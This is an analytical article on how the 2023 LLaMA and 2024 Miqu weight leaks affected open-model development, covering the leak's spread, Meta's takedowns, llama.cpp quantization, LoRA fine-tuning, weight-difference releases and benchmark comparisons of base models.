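# What the LLaMA and Miqu weight leaks did to the pace of open model development

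## The two leaks and how their effect can be measured

LLaMA is a family of large language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the models only to researchers whose applications it approved, but about a week later someone posted the files on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, making them available to anyone. Miqu, a model by the French company Mistral, became public in late January 2024. VentureBeat reported that an employee of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked a compressed copy. Within days, some engineers ranked it among the best models that anyone could download.

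Developers built a great deal on these models, but the leaks caused only the part that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Some developers had LLaMA from Meta itself, others could have worked with weaker models that were already public, and in July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, to the public.

### What a leaked model contains

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and almost everything the model can do depends on them. The program that runs them is short, and Meta had published its own. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, alter it and pass it on, and the developer can do little about it. Users of a service such as ChatGPT, by contrast, send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back, and OpenAI can change the model or close an account.

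Developers usually train a model in two stages that differ enormously in cost. The first produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly but has not been trained to follow instructions. LLaMA came as four base models, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights (7B, 13B and so on). In an interview of 6 March 2023, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, explained that asking such a model what the theory of relativity is will not work well, and that the user should instead type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model continue.

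*Fine-tuning* is the second stage, in which the developer continues training on a much smaller dataset, such as a collection of questions with good answers. A *derivative* is any model made from another model's weights, whether by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or compressing it.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the computing used in the first stage of training in GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip). The 7B model took 82,432 GPU-hours and the 65B model 1,022,362. Presser put the rent of such a chip at about $2 an hour, so those two runs would have cost about $165,000 and $2 million. Developing the whole family occupied 2,048 chips for about five months, so at the same rate the computing would have cost more than $10 million.

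In late March 2023, the company Nomic AI made a chatbot called GPT4All from LLaMA 7B. *GPT4All* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) reports that the final model took about eight hours to train on eight GPUs of the type used for LLaMA 7B, at a cost of about $100. That is 64 GPU-hours. Training LLaMA 7B itself took 82,432, almost 1,300 times as many. Nomic AI kept the cost down by using LoRA, a method that freezes the original model's weights and trains only a small added set. The company spent about $1,300 in total on research and development, including the sample answers it bought from OpenAI.

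A little fine-tuning also improves the model considerably. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned the 65B model once, with a simple recipe, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many school and university subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. An outsider with the leaked files could therefore skip the million-dollar pretraining and go straight to hundred-dollar fine-tuning.

Memory was the other obstacle. Meta distributed LLaMA with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight. *Quantization* stores each weight less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. The memory columns below show the number of weights multiplied by the size of each weight. Running a model takes somewhat more memory.

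| Model | GPU-hours to train | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 82,432 | 13 GB | 3.4 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 135,168 | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| LLaMA 33B | 530,432 | 65 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 1,022,362 | 130 GB | 33 GB |

The smallest model fits in an ordinary laptop's memory when its weights are stored at 4 bits each, but the largest needs several data-centre chips at 16 bits.

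The leak gave people LLaMA's files but did not change Meta's licence, which allowed only noncommercial research. A licence limits what people may lawfully do with the files, but it doesn't technically prevent other uses. Hobbyists could ignore the licence more easily than companies could. Nomic AI found heavy demand for a version of its model that businesses could use, so it repeated its training on GPT-J, an older and weaker base model whose licence allowed commercial use. GPT-J was an *open-weight model*, which is any model whose developer lets the public download the weights, whatever the licence.

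### From application form to torrent

In its 24 February announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta promised access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. According to Meta's *LLaMA* repository on GitHub, applicants filled in a Google form and, if Meta approved, received an email with a link to download the weights.

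On Friday 3 March a link to the files appeared on 4chan and spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders also send pieces of the file to each other, so no central server needs to hold it. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, the poster used the name "llamanon" and chose a thread for chatbot hobbyists. The magazine dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, a day earlier than most accounts.

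Someone then filed a pull request, a proposal to change a repository's contents, on Meta's own LLaMA page. They suggested adding the torrent next to the application form to "save bandwidth". On 4 March another pull request linked to copies on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models. By the end of that weekend, Analytics India Magazine reported, users had the smallest model running on a single RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card.

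The leaker had accidentally included in the torrent the personal download link that Meta had sent them, and it still worked. Presser found the link in a half-finished download and publicized it, and people downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta for about two hours until Meta disabled the link. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying all four models, 235 gigabytes in total, to storage at Cloudflare, which doesn't charge for downloads, and setting up a short script to download them from there. On the script's GitHub page, *llama-dl*, Presser, writing as shawwn, reported that all four sizes downloaded in 98 minutes, compared with about six hours by torrent.

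Meta turned to copyright law. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove the copies on its site, and Hugging Face complied. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights and shared the wording of a takedown request that called one such upload "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) demanded the removal of llama-dl and alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

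None of this brought the files back. The GitHub repositories held only a script of a few lines, while the weights were on Cloudflare's servers and on the disks of everyone who had already run it. Presser guessed that thousands of people had. A torrent keeps working as long as its participants hold one complete copy between them. The weights were also available on Hugging Face, where *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a page by the user Neko-Institute-of-Science, offered a converted version and a link to a torrent of all the sizes, labelled 4 April 2023, four weeks after the first takedowns.

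### What would have happened without the leak

LLaMA's restricted release and the leak a week later had separate effects, though writers often treat them as one event. The *release effect* is the difference between Meta keeping LLaMA to itself and giving the weights to approved researchers. The *leak effect* is the difference between the restricted release without a leak and what actually happened.

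Much of what people credit to LLaMA came from its official release rather than the leak. The paper was public from the start, and it listed the sources of training text, their proportions and the main training settings. It also showed that a fairly small model trained for longer on more text can match a far larger one, a finding any laboratory could use without the weights. LLaMA 13B beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most of the tests in the paper. Approved researchers could also fine-tune the models and publish their methods and data without the leak.

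LLaMA was not the only model to build on, and more were on the way. Touvron and colleagues name OPT, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and GLM as earlier models that outsiders could study, though they judge none of them competitive with the best closed models. Soon after the leak, The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* noted numerous efforts to make large language models openly available.

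Failing to separate the two effects can greatly exaggerate the leak's importance. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that laboratories should have to release small versions of their best models, calls the LLaMA family's uptake a "natural experiment" and reports about 15,800 citations of the original paper and 7.7 million downloads of the most popular variant. Both figures run to 2025, long after Meta itself had released Llama 2 and its successors to the public, and anyone could read and cite the original paper without having the weights. The figures may be good evidence that open weights attract use, but they don't measure what the leak added.

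The size of the leak's effect depends heavily on how freely Meta was granting access. If almost every serious applicant got the weights within days, the leak saved most researchers only an application and a short wait, but if Meta turned many away, the leak gave them the weights months earlier than they would otherwise have had them. Reports conflict on how easy it was to get access. The Decoder, going by Reddit comments, wrote that Meta gave access without much questioning, whereas 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* described industry researchers and well-known enthusiasts whose applications had failed for no apparent reason. Both could be true of different applicants. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. When Meta announced Llama 2 the following month, it gave a figure of more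 than 100,000 for requests, but not one for approvals.

### The head start

For people without Meta's approval, the leak mattered until an equally good model was legitimately available. An *authorised substitute* is an open-weight model, released by its developer, that is at least as good as the leaked one for a given use. The *head start* is the time between the leak and the release of the first authorised substitute.

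If Llama 2 is taken as the substitute, the LLaMA leak gave a head start of 137 days, from 3 March to 18 July 2023 (138 days using Analytics India Magazine's date for the leak). Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported the July release, and the accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), offers the model for research and commercial use. The head start depends on the use. It was shorter where a smaller or weaker model would do, because a substitute came sooner. A company that wanted to sell a product lawfully got no head start, since the leaked files came without a commercial licence.

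The direct effect of the leak is roughly the derivative work that people without authorised access did in that window. Suppose Meta refused a hobbyist access, and the hobbyist fine-tuned the leaked 7B model on 15 April. Without the leak, the hobbyist could have done much the same with Llama 2 from 18 July, so the leak brought the project forward by 94 days. A university group with Meta's approval, doing the same work that day, gained nothing from the leak. This count is probably still too high, because some people who used the leaked files would have got approval had they asked, and others would have used GPT-J or OPT instead.

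One limit of this measure is that it treats the date of the substitute as fixed, when the leak itself may have changed it. If the leak led Meta to release Llama 2 openly sooner, outsiders would have waited longer than 137 days without it, and the measure understates the leak's effect. If the leak made some developers more cautious, it delayed substitutes and so caused part of the window itself. Touvron and colleagues had already written in February that they planned to release larger models, so some successor was coming, but its timing and terms were still open.

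The other limit is that some results of those months lasted beyond July. GPT4All began as a single LLaMA derivative. By August 2023, Anand and colleagues report, it had become a general program for running models on ordinary computers, with over 50,000 monthly users and support for more than 35 models. Habits carried over as well. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, quotes a member who was fine-tuning Yi-34B, a later model from a Chinese company, on a single graphics card at home. If the leak led people to develop such tools and skills earlier, it sped up work on models that had nothing to do with LLaMA, which a count ending on 18 July would miss. It is harder to say how much of this effect came from the leak, since people with approved access were writing software too.

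### Why two leaks make a weak experiment

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that divides people into affected and unaffected groups as if at random. The leaks did not divide developers this way. The LLaMA torrent was available to every developer in the world at once, so there is no comparable group without access to it.

The timing also makes the leak's effect hard to isolate. LLaMA leaked seven days after its release, so a rise in activity during March could be a response to either event. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eleven days after the leak, and Anand and colleagues say that its secrecy and restrictions led several developers, themselves included, to start work on open alternatives. Some of that work would have gone into other base models if LLaMA had stayed with approved researchers.

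Miqu helps less than a second case normally would. It came out almost eleven months after LLaMA, already compressed, when several good open-weight models were available, so a difference between the two outcomes could have many causes. People also leak models that others badly want, so leaked models would probably have attracted unusual interest under any terms of access. The closest thing to a comparison group is the researchers who already had LLaMA from Meta. If their output rose in March as steeply as everyone else's, the leak was probably not the main reason for the rise. This comparison requires knowing whom Meta had approved.

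## How the first projects obtained LLaMA's weights

In the spring of 2023, the developers of a project built on LLaMA needed the model's weights, and in most cases so did each user who wanted to run the result. Even if the leak mattered little to the developers, it could matter a great deal to the users.

Developers rarely recorded where they got their copy of the weights. The table lists nine of the best-known projects from March to May 2023. "Not established" means the evidence doesn't favour either route.

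| Date (2023) | Project | Makers | What they built | Stated cost | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | llama.cpp | Georgi Gerganov | Program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor | None | Not established; Gerganov had filled in Meta's form |
| 13 March | Alpaca | Stanford University | LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions | Under $600 | Meta's approval, as VentureBeat reported |
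| 13 March | Alpaca-LoRA | Eric J. Wang | Alpaca's recipe on one gaming card | None | Inference: unauthorised copy on Hugging Face |
| 28 March | GPT4All | Nomic AI | Chatbot from LLaMA 7B | About $100 for the final run | Not established |
| 30 March | Vicuna | LMSYS (five universities) | Chatbot from LLaMA 13B | About $300 | Not established |
| 3 April | Koala | UC Berkeley | Chatbot from LLaMA 13B | Under $100 | Not established |
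| April | WizardLM | Microsoft and Peking University | LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on harder instructions | None | Not established |
| April | OpenAssistant-LLaMA | LAION and volunteers | LLaMA 33B fine-tuned on volunteers' conversations | None | Not established |
| May | QLoRA and Guanaco | University of Washington | Cheaper fine-tuning method, and chatbots up to 65B | One day on one GPU for the 65B | Not established |

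Stanford's team very probably had permission. VentureBeat wrote in May 2023 that Meta had given Stanford the weights for Alpaca under its case-by-case arrangement. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) don't say in *Alpaca* how they got the weights, but they thank Meta for releasing the models, and they asked it for guidance before publishing any weights of their own. A team working from a torrent is very unlikely to have drawn Meta's attention this way.

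Alpaca-LoRA, by contrast, appears to have used a third-party copy of the weights. Wang, a programmer, started the project on the afternoon of 13 March, the day Stanford announced Alpaca. The file history of *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) shows that less than three hours after the first upload, Wang changed the script that runs the model and labelled the change "decapoda". An account called decapoda-research had put a converted copy of LLaMA 7B on Hugging Face, and a later version of Wang's script names that copy as the model to download. *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf* (baffo32, 2023) is a re-upload of the copy with part of its history, including an "Initial import of LLaMA-7B" dated 5 March, two days after the torrent appeared and eight days before Wang started the project.

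Wang may also have had Meta's approval, and so may whoever uploaded the copy, but the people who ran the script received the weights without applying to anyone. Wang was aware of the problem. On 14 March, the *Alpaca-LoRA* to-do list included "Better disclaimers about why using LLaMA without permission is very bad!"

Anand and colleagues never write how Nomic AI obtained the LLaMA weights for GPT4All. They count GPT4All among several "grassroots efforts" to fine-tune LLaMA and mention in the same sentence that the weights had leaked, but this doesn't establish that Nomic AI used the leaked copy. Their first report, from March 2023, mentions only "an instance of LLaMA 7B". LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) doesn't state how LMSYS obtained the weights either.

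Gerganov came closest to saying directly how he got the weights. On the podcast Changelog, a few days after llama.cpp came out, a host asked whether he had needed to agree to Meta's strict terms. "I submitted a form, but…", Gerganov replied, and the hosts laughed. He left the sentence unfinished, so listeners can only guess at the rest. He added that keeping the weights private made it fine.

### How many people Meta approved

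Meta seems to have approved only a small minority of applicants. In July 2023, Axios reported more than 100,000 requests, and on 5 December 2023, The New York Times reported that 4,000 researchers had access. If the two figures cover the same months, Meta approved about one request in 25.

That ratio is rough. Some people may have applied twice, and the request count still includes applicants who got tired of waiting and used the torrent. Others will have applied after the leak to comply with the licence. Even so, tens of thousands of people apparently filled in a form to request the weights and didn't get them from Meta, at least not before Llama 2.

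First-hand accounts nevertheless describe an easy process. In an online discussion of the leak, one applicant recalled getting the weights very quickly after writing "None" in the required field for previous publications. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a chatbot that the software engineer and 4chan user Alfredo Ortega built from the 13B model for the chat service Discord. Users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega maintained that the download was legitimate. If so, Meta approved applicants well outside academic research.

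These accounts can be true even if Meta refused most requests, since people who were approved are more likely to describe the experience than people who heard nothing. Timing may also be part of the explanation. Ten days after Meta's announcement, *The LLaMA is out of the bag* estimated that thousands of people already had access and, on second-hand information, described the controls as weak. If that estimate was right, Meta approved a large share of the eventual 4,000 within days, and later applicants had a much lower chance of approval.

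### Running LLaMA on an ordinary computer

Large language models normally run on data-centre GPUs, but Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, wanted to run LLaMA on a MacBook's main processor. He wrote a program to do this, *llama.cpp* (2023), and said in its first description that it "was hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly. The program didn't depend on other software. It came without weights, so users had to obtain them themselves and put them in a folder.

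The program depended on 4-bit quantization. The method groups the weights into blocks of 32. In each block it finds the largest weight, ignoring the sign, and divides it by 7 to get a step size. It then rounds each weight to the nearest whole number of steps between −7 and 7, so the error is at most half a step. That number fits in 4 bits, and the step size is stored once for the block. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 steps, or 0.2.

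The step sizes take up room as well. Each is a 32-bit number that 32 weights share, so it adds one bit per weight, and the true cost is 5 bits per weight:

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits, without step sizes | At 5 bits, with step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 13 GB | 3.4 GB | 4.2 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB | 41 GB |

Gerganov's first test run is consistent with this. The program's output listed the 7B model at 4,017 megabytes (of 1,048,576 bytes each), or 4.2 billion bytes. Gerganov had calculated, on the day LLaMA came out or soon after, that the 65B model would need about 40 GB, and concluded that it would fit in a MacBook's memory. MacBooks with 64 GB were on sale.

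Smaller files also make a model faster. The processor uses nearly all the weights to produce each token (a word or a piece of one), and on ordinary computers fetching them from memory takes much of the time. Gerganov's Mac needed about 55 milliseconds per token with the 7B model, or roughly 18 tokens a second. Part of the speed came from Arm Neon, processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. The text started coherently but usually deteriorated after 30 or 40 tokens, and Gerganov did not yet know how much the quantization had reduced its quality.

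Other people immediately improved the program, as Simon Willison (2023) recorded in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 March, one programmer ran the 7B model on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. Another released Dalai, which let people start LLaMA with a single command. On Monday a third ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and by Tuesday someone had it running on an older Pixel 5 at one second per token.

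In April, Justine (2023) described a change to how llama.cpp loads a model's weights. Until then, the program had copied the weights into its own memory every time it started. With memory mapping, the operating system treats the file on disk as if it were already in memory and fetches parts as the program needs them. Restarting became almost instant, and a PC with 32 GB of memory could comfortably run the 33B model, which takes 20 GB after quantization.

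Gerganov was able to write llama.cpp in an evening because most of the pieces already existed. His earlier project, whisper.cpp, ran OpenAI's speech recognition model on ordinary processors, and both programs use ggml, his library for this sort of calculation. In the Changelog interview, Gerganov said he had added 4-bit quantization to ggml a few days before LLaMA's release, intending it for speech recognition. There was also working code for GPT-J, an older open-weight model with a design so similar to LLaMA's that the code needed only a few changes to run LLaMA.

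So Gerganov could have released a 4-bit GPT-J that same March without LLaMA or its leak, but it would probably have attracted far fewer helpers. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) wrote that dozens of open language models had appeared in recent years, but none had been useful, easy to run at home and open enough to tinker with all at once. Willison credited LLaMA and llama.cpp together with changing that, and had expected the change to take a few more years.

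For most people trying llama.cpp that week, the torrent would probably have been the quickest way to get the files. Willison's *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* gave readers two options, Meta's form and the torrent link in the pull request on Meta's page. The rest of the instructions were the same for both. Readers who chose the form might have had to wait, and probably wouldn't have been approved.

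### Fine-tuning on one graphics card

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Ordinary fine-tuning stores each weight, the latest correction calculated for it, and two running averages that steady the corrections. The weight and the correction take 2 bytes each and the averages take 4 bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per weight. The 7B model therefore needs 80 GB and the 65B model about 780 GB, not counting the memory used to process the training text.

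Taori and colleagues at Stanford began with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for three hours on eight 80 GB GPUs, which would cost less than $100 to rent. Five of them compared the resulting model with text-davinci-003 in a small blind test, and the two did about equally well.

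Wang did much the same on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. *Alpaca-LoRA* reports that the training took less than five hours and that the answers were comparable to Alpaca's, "though possibly with more minor mistakes". Wang used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that other researchers had introduced in 2021 and that Nomic AI also used for GPT4All.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large square or rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. In LLaMA 7B a typical matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and adds a correction, so that the model uses

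*W* + *BA*

where *B* has 4,096 rows and only, say, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized matrix, but the two together contain just 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as *W*. The number 8 is the *rank*, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. Developers find that a low rank is often enough, presumably because teaching a model to answer questions changes its behaviour in fairly simple ways.

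LLaMA 7B has 32 layers. If a developer adds such a correction to two matrices in each, training adjusts about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06% of the model. The corrections and running averages for so few numbers take almost no memory. Training doesn't alter the frozen weights, so they can stay compressed. At 8 bits they take 6.7 GB, which leaves plenty of room on a 24 GB card. Wang used bitsandbytes, a library by the researcher Tim Dettmers, to handle the compressed weights.

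In May 2023 Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published QLoRA, which keeps the frozen weights at 4 bits and trains the adapters at higher precision. Most weights lie close to zero, so QLoRA places more of the 16 available values there, while llama.cpp spaces them evenly and wastes some. The method reduced the memory needed to fine-tune the 65B model from about 780 GB to less than 48 GB, the capacity of a single professional GPU. The group used it to make the Guanaco chatbots, which range from 7B to 65B.

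LoRA, 8-bit compression and the 4-bit code in ggml are thus all older than LLaMA. Programmers wrote llama.cpp and Alpaca-LoRA specifically for LLaMA. QLoRA dates from the same months and was demonstrated mainly on LLaMA, but it works on other models too. A university group could have developed it using weights obtained with Meta's approval, so it did not require the leak, though the leak gave more people a 65B model to try it on.

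Much of this software is still in use in 2026. People who work with open-weight models at home still commonly use LoRA and 4-bit files. Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, and in November it released version 1.1.0 of llama.cpp, which runs models from Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and many others. Willison wrote in response to the February news that other tools, such as Ollama and LM Studio, had mostly taken on the work of making the software pleasant to use. Few if any of their users today run the original LLaMA.

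### Publishing only the difference

Meta's licence did not let academic teams share LLaMA's weights, which made it hard to release models fine-tuned from LLaMA, since these were still mostly LLaMA. Stanford published its data and code on 13 March but held back its model's weights while it waited to hear from Meta.

It later released a *weight difference*, a file made by subtracting each of LLaMA's weights from the corresponding weight in Alpaca. If a weight is 0.213 in LLaMA and 0.220 in Alpaca, the file contains 0.007. The file is useless alone, but anyone with LLaMA's weights can add them to it to recover Alpaca. Stanford's instructions are to convert Meta's weights to the format that Hugging Face's software uses, download the difference, and run a short program that combines them.

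LMSYS did the same with Vicuna, "to comply with the LLaMA model license". OpenAssistant used a variant that compares the two files bit by bit instead of subtracting numbers. A LoRA adapter doesn't need this step, because *B* and *A* are already separate from the original weights, and its files are far smaller. Nomic AI first published GPT4All as an adapter. On 28 March, Anand and colleagues linked to it and wrote that they were not distributing LLaMA 7B itself.

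They didn't keep to this for long. For people who wanted to run GPT4All at home, Anand and colleagues also offered a 3.9 GB file, the size of the complete 7B model quantized to 4 bits. Anyone who downloaded it had, in effect, a slightly altered and compressed LLaMA, without needing the form or the torrent. It was the easiest way to get a LLaMA chatbot at the time, and the project collected more than 20,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub in its first week. Stars are a weak sign of use, but that is five times the number of researchers Meta reportedly gave access to.

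Publishing the difference between a model's weights and LLaMA's keeps the model limited to approved users only while nobody else has LLaMA's weights. After 3 March anyone could get them. The unofficial copies on Hugging Face were more convenient for rebuilding the model than the official download, because they were already in the format that Stanford and LMSYS asked for. People could download the copy and the difference separately, and neither file's publisher had to deal with Meta's approval list.

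Wang's script was downloading LLaMA from Hugging Face a week after Meta had asked the site to remove such files. jeffwan reposted the decapoda-research copy on the page *LLama 7B Hugging Face model* and offered to delete it if it broke any policy. The page at one point showed 11,946 downloads in a month, but that figure includes automatic downloads by programs, so the number of people was probably much lower. Another copy, *llama 7b*, relied on visitors' honesty, with a notice that it was only for people whom Meta had approved and who had lost their files or couldn't convert them.

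The leak therefore let more people use work that didn't depend on it. Stanford would have released Alpaca's data, code and weight difference anyway, for the few thousand people who had LLaMA legitimately. Because of the leak, hobbyists with gaming graphics cards could use them too.

### Whether the leak or the release opened LLaMA to developers

VentureBeat credited the leak, not Meta's release, with letting developers around the world "fully access a GPT-level LLM for the first time". The article's supporting reason, that Meta's release did not allow commercial use, is weak because the leak did not allow it either.

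Alpaca also counts against a strong version of the claim. It showed how cheaply LLaMA could be turned into a chatbot, and the same article reports that its team had Meta's permission. LMSYS adapted Alpaca's training scripts for Vicuna, Wang set out to reproduce its results, and Nomic AI followed its advice on preparing data. Without the torrent, Stanford could still have published Alpaca on the same day, and these developers would have known the method, though they might not have had a model to use it on.

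The claim is largely accurate about how many developers got access. Approval for 4,000 researchers is a wide release by the standards of academic software, but it is not worldwide access, and most of the known requests apparently failed. On 18 March, Replicate's *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023) marvelled at how much people had built in three weeks around weights that Meta had not released widely, and added: "Legitimately, at least." Replicate, which runs models for customers, clearly assumed that many of the builders had obtained the weights without Meta's approval.

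Without LLaMA, developers would still have had other open-weight models to work on, including GPT-J and the Pythia family. OpenAssistant fine-tuned a Pythia model as well as LLaMA, and on 12 April Databricks released Dolly, a commercially usable chatbot built on an authorised base model. Most of the people who downloaded the leaked files could have fine-tuned one of these models in the same weeks, with the same adapters and much the same data.

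Nomic AI first built GPT4All on LLaMA, then built a commercially usable version on GPT-J with more varied training data. Anand and colleagues report that the GPT-J version did not outperform the other prominent open models. For the next version, GPT4All-Snoozy, Nomic returned to LLaMA, this time the 13B model, because it was a better base than GPT-J, but this again ruled out commercial use.

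## How much better LLaMA was, and when authorised models caught up

In March 2023 developers could already fine-tune Pythia, OPT or GPT-J. The leak's benefit to them depends on how much better LLaMA was than those models and how soon a developer publicly released an equally good one.

### The same fine-tuning on four base models

Chatbots of 2023 are hard to compare because each team chose its own base model and fine-tuning data. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) kept the data fixed by fine-tuning four base models, each with just under 7 billion weights, on the same mix of seven public datasets. They then gave all four the same six tests. People wrote some of the example answers in the mix, and OpenAI's models generated others.

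| Test | What it involves | OPT | Pythia | LLaMA | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 32.6 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| GSM | School maths problems in words | 13.5 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning | 27.9 | 29.2 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| TyDiQA | Questions in 11 languages about a given passage | 24.1 | 32.8 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
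| Codex-Eval | Short programs, with ten attempts at each | 8.9 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 33.9 |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests, with GPT-4 judging the answers against text-davinci-003's | 25.9 | 23.5 | 48.6 | 57.3 |
| **Average** | | **22.2** | **26.2** | **38.3** | **45.7** |
| Training text (tokens) | | 180 billion | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |

LLaMA beat OPT and Pythia on every test. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Pythia scored about 35% and LLaMA about 45%.

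The gap was widest on AlpacaEval. On the other five tests, fine-tuned Pythia averages 26.7 and fine-tuned LLaMA averages 36.2. LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning also averages 26.7 on those five. By this measure, starting from LLaMA instead of Pythia helped a developer about as much as all the fine-tuning did.

Wang and colleagues think LLaMA's advantage probably comes from the amount of training text. LLaMA 7B was trained on about 150 tokens per weight, compared with 43 for Pythia. OPT probably went through its 180 billion tokens more than once, since Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) write in *Pythia* that they chose 300 billion tokens to match OPT. They built Pythia to study how models learn, not to get the best possible scores, but it performed much like OPT and BLOOM, which supports treating all three as the standard of the time.

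Because the fine-tuning data, the tests and the approximate size are the same, the differences in score come from the base models. The experiment doesn't show which feature of a base model matters, since the four also differ in their choice of training text and in technical details. More text alone is clearly not enough. Stability AI trained its StableLM models on 800 billion tokens, nearly as many as LLaMA 7B, yet the chat version scored 24.4 on MMLU, no better than guessing. The experiment may also favour LLaMA slightly, because Wang and colleagues had compared the individual datasets on LLaMA 13B.

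A bigger old model would not have closed the gap. OPT came in sizes up to 175 billion weights, but Guillaume Lample of Meta wrote in his LLaMA announcement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023), that LLaMA 13B beat OPT on most benchmarks. The largest OPT also needs about 350 GB of memory at 16 bits, far more than a hobbyist's computer has.

### The chatbots that people used

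LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (22 June 2023) ranks the finished chatbots on MMLU and two measures that LMSYS developed.

In *Chatbot Arena*, visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one chatbot's rating is *d* points above another's, it should win a share of their contests equal to

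1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

which is 57% for a lead of 50 points and 76% for a lead of 200. A rating depends on which opponents are available. When LMSYS added GPT-4 and two other proprietary chatbots in early May, the ratings of all the open models fell a little, as it reported in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023).

*MT-bench* is a quicker test, with 80 questions and follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and maths. GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. LMSYS found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. It also warned that such a judge may favour long answers and answers like its own, and that it makes mistakes in grading maths. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval. Among their 13B models, the win rate correlated strongly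 (0.96) with the number of different tokens in the answers.

| Chatbot | Base model | MT-bench | Arena rating | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Proprietary | 7.94 | 1130 | 70.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | LLaMA 33B | 7.12 | – | 59.2 |
| OpenAssistant-LLaMA-30B | LLaMA 33B | 6.41 | – | 56.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaMA 13B | 6.39 | 1061 | 52.1 |
| MPT-30B-chat | MPT-30B | 6.39 | – | 50.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | LLaMA 7B | 6.00 | 1008 | 47.1 |
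| MPT-7B-Chat | MPT-7B | 5.42 | 956 | 32.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | MPT-30B | 5.22 | – | 47.8 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Falcon-40B | 5.17 | – | 54.7 |
| H2O-Oasst-OpenLLaMA-13B | OpenLLaMA 13B | 4.63 | – | 42.8 |
| OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B | Pythia-12B | 4.32 | 924 | 27.0 |
| Dolly-V2-12B | Pythia-12B | 3.28 | 850 | 25.7 |
| LLaMA-13B, not fine-tuned | – | 2.61 | 826 | 47.0 |

Many developers called LLaMA 33B "30B", so the two labels mean the same model.

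Fine-tuning data affects MT-bench scores so strongly that a small gap is weak evidence about the base models. The LLaMA 13B versions of Vicuna, WizardLM, Koala and Alpaca scored 6.39, 6.35, 5.35 and 4.53. The two versions of MPT-30B were more than a point apart. LLaMA 13B without fine-tuning came last in the table, although it beat OpenAssistant-Pythia by 20 points on MMLU.

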